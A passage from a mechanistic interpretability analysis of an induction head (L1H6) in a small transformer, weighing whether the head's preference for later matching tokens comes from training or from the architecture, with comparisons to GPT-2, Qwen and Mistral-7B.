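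A second matching token therefore multiplies attention by about 2.2. With a slope of 0.003 per token, a match would have to be about 270 tokens later for position to have the same effect. The comparison is rough, because the slope comes from GPT-2 and the match strengths from Mistral-7B, but it suggests that in ordinary text a small difference in matching context will usually outweigh a large difference in position.

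### Why larger models cannot settle the question for L1H6

The differences between heads rule out the strongest form of the by-product explanation, in which the causal mask makes every induction head favour later tokens, but they don't explain why L1H6 does. Qwen and Mistral use rotary embeddings, which let a head build distance directly into its attention scores. GPT-2 has learned positional embeddings like the studied model's, but it also has feed-forward layers and many more attention layers, either of which could strengthen, cancel or reverse a positional signal before it reaches an induction head.

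Larger models also have many induction heads, so one can favour the latest match while another weights all matches equally. The studied model has only one, L1H6. If training selected its preference for later tokens, that preference is probably a compromise between what suits words like "Marta", whose successor rarely changes, and what suits words like "the", whose successors change all the time. Such a compromise could easily be a slight preference, and a harmless side effect of the architecture would look the same.

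The two explanations lead to different predictions about individual tokens. A query depends on the current token, so L1H6 could learn a steeper tilt for some tokens than for others. If training selects the tilt because it helps prediction, it should be steeper for tokens whose successors change quickly, and so steeper after "the" than after "Marta". A by-product of the architecture might also vary from token to token, but there would be no reason for it to follow this pattern. Farrell's averages over random tokens cannot show whether the pattern exists.
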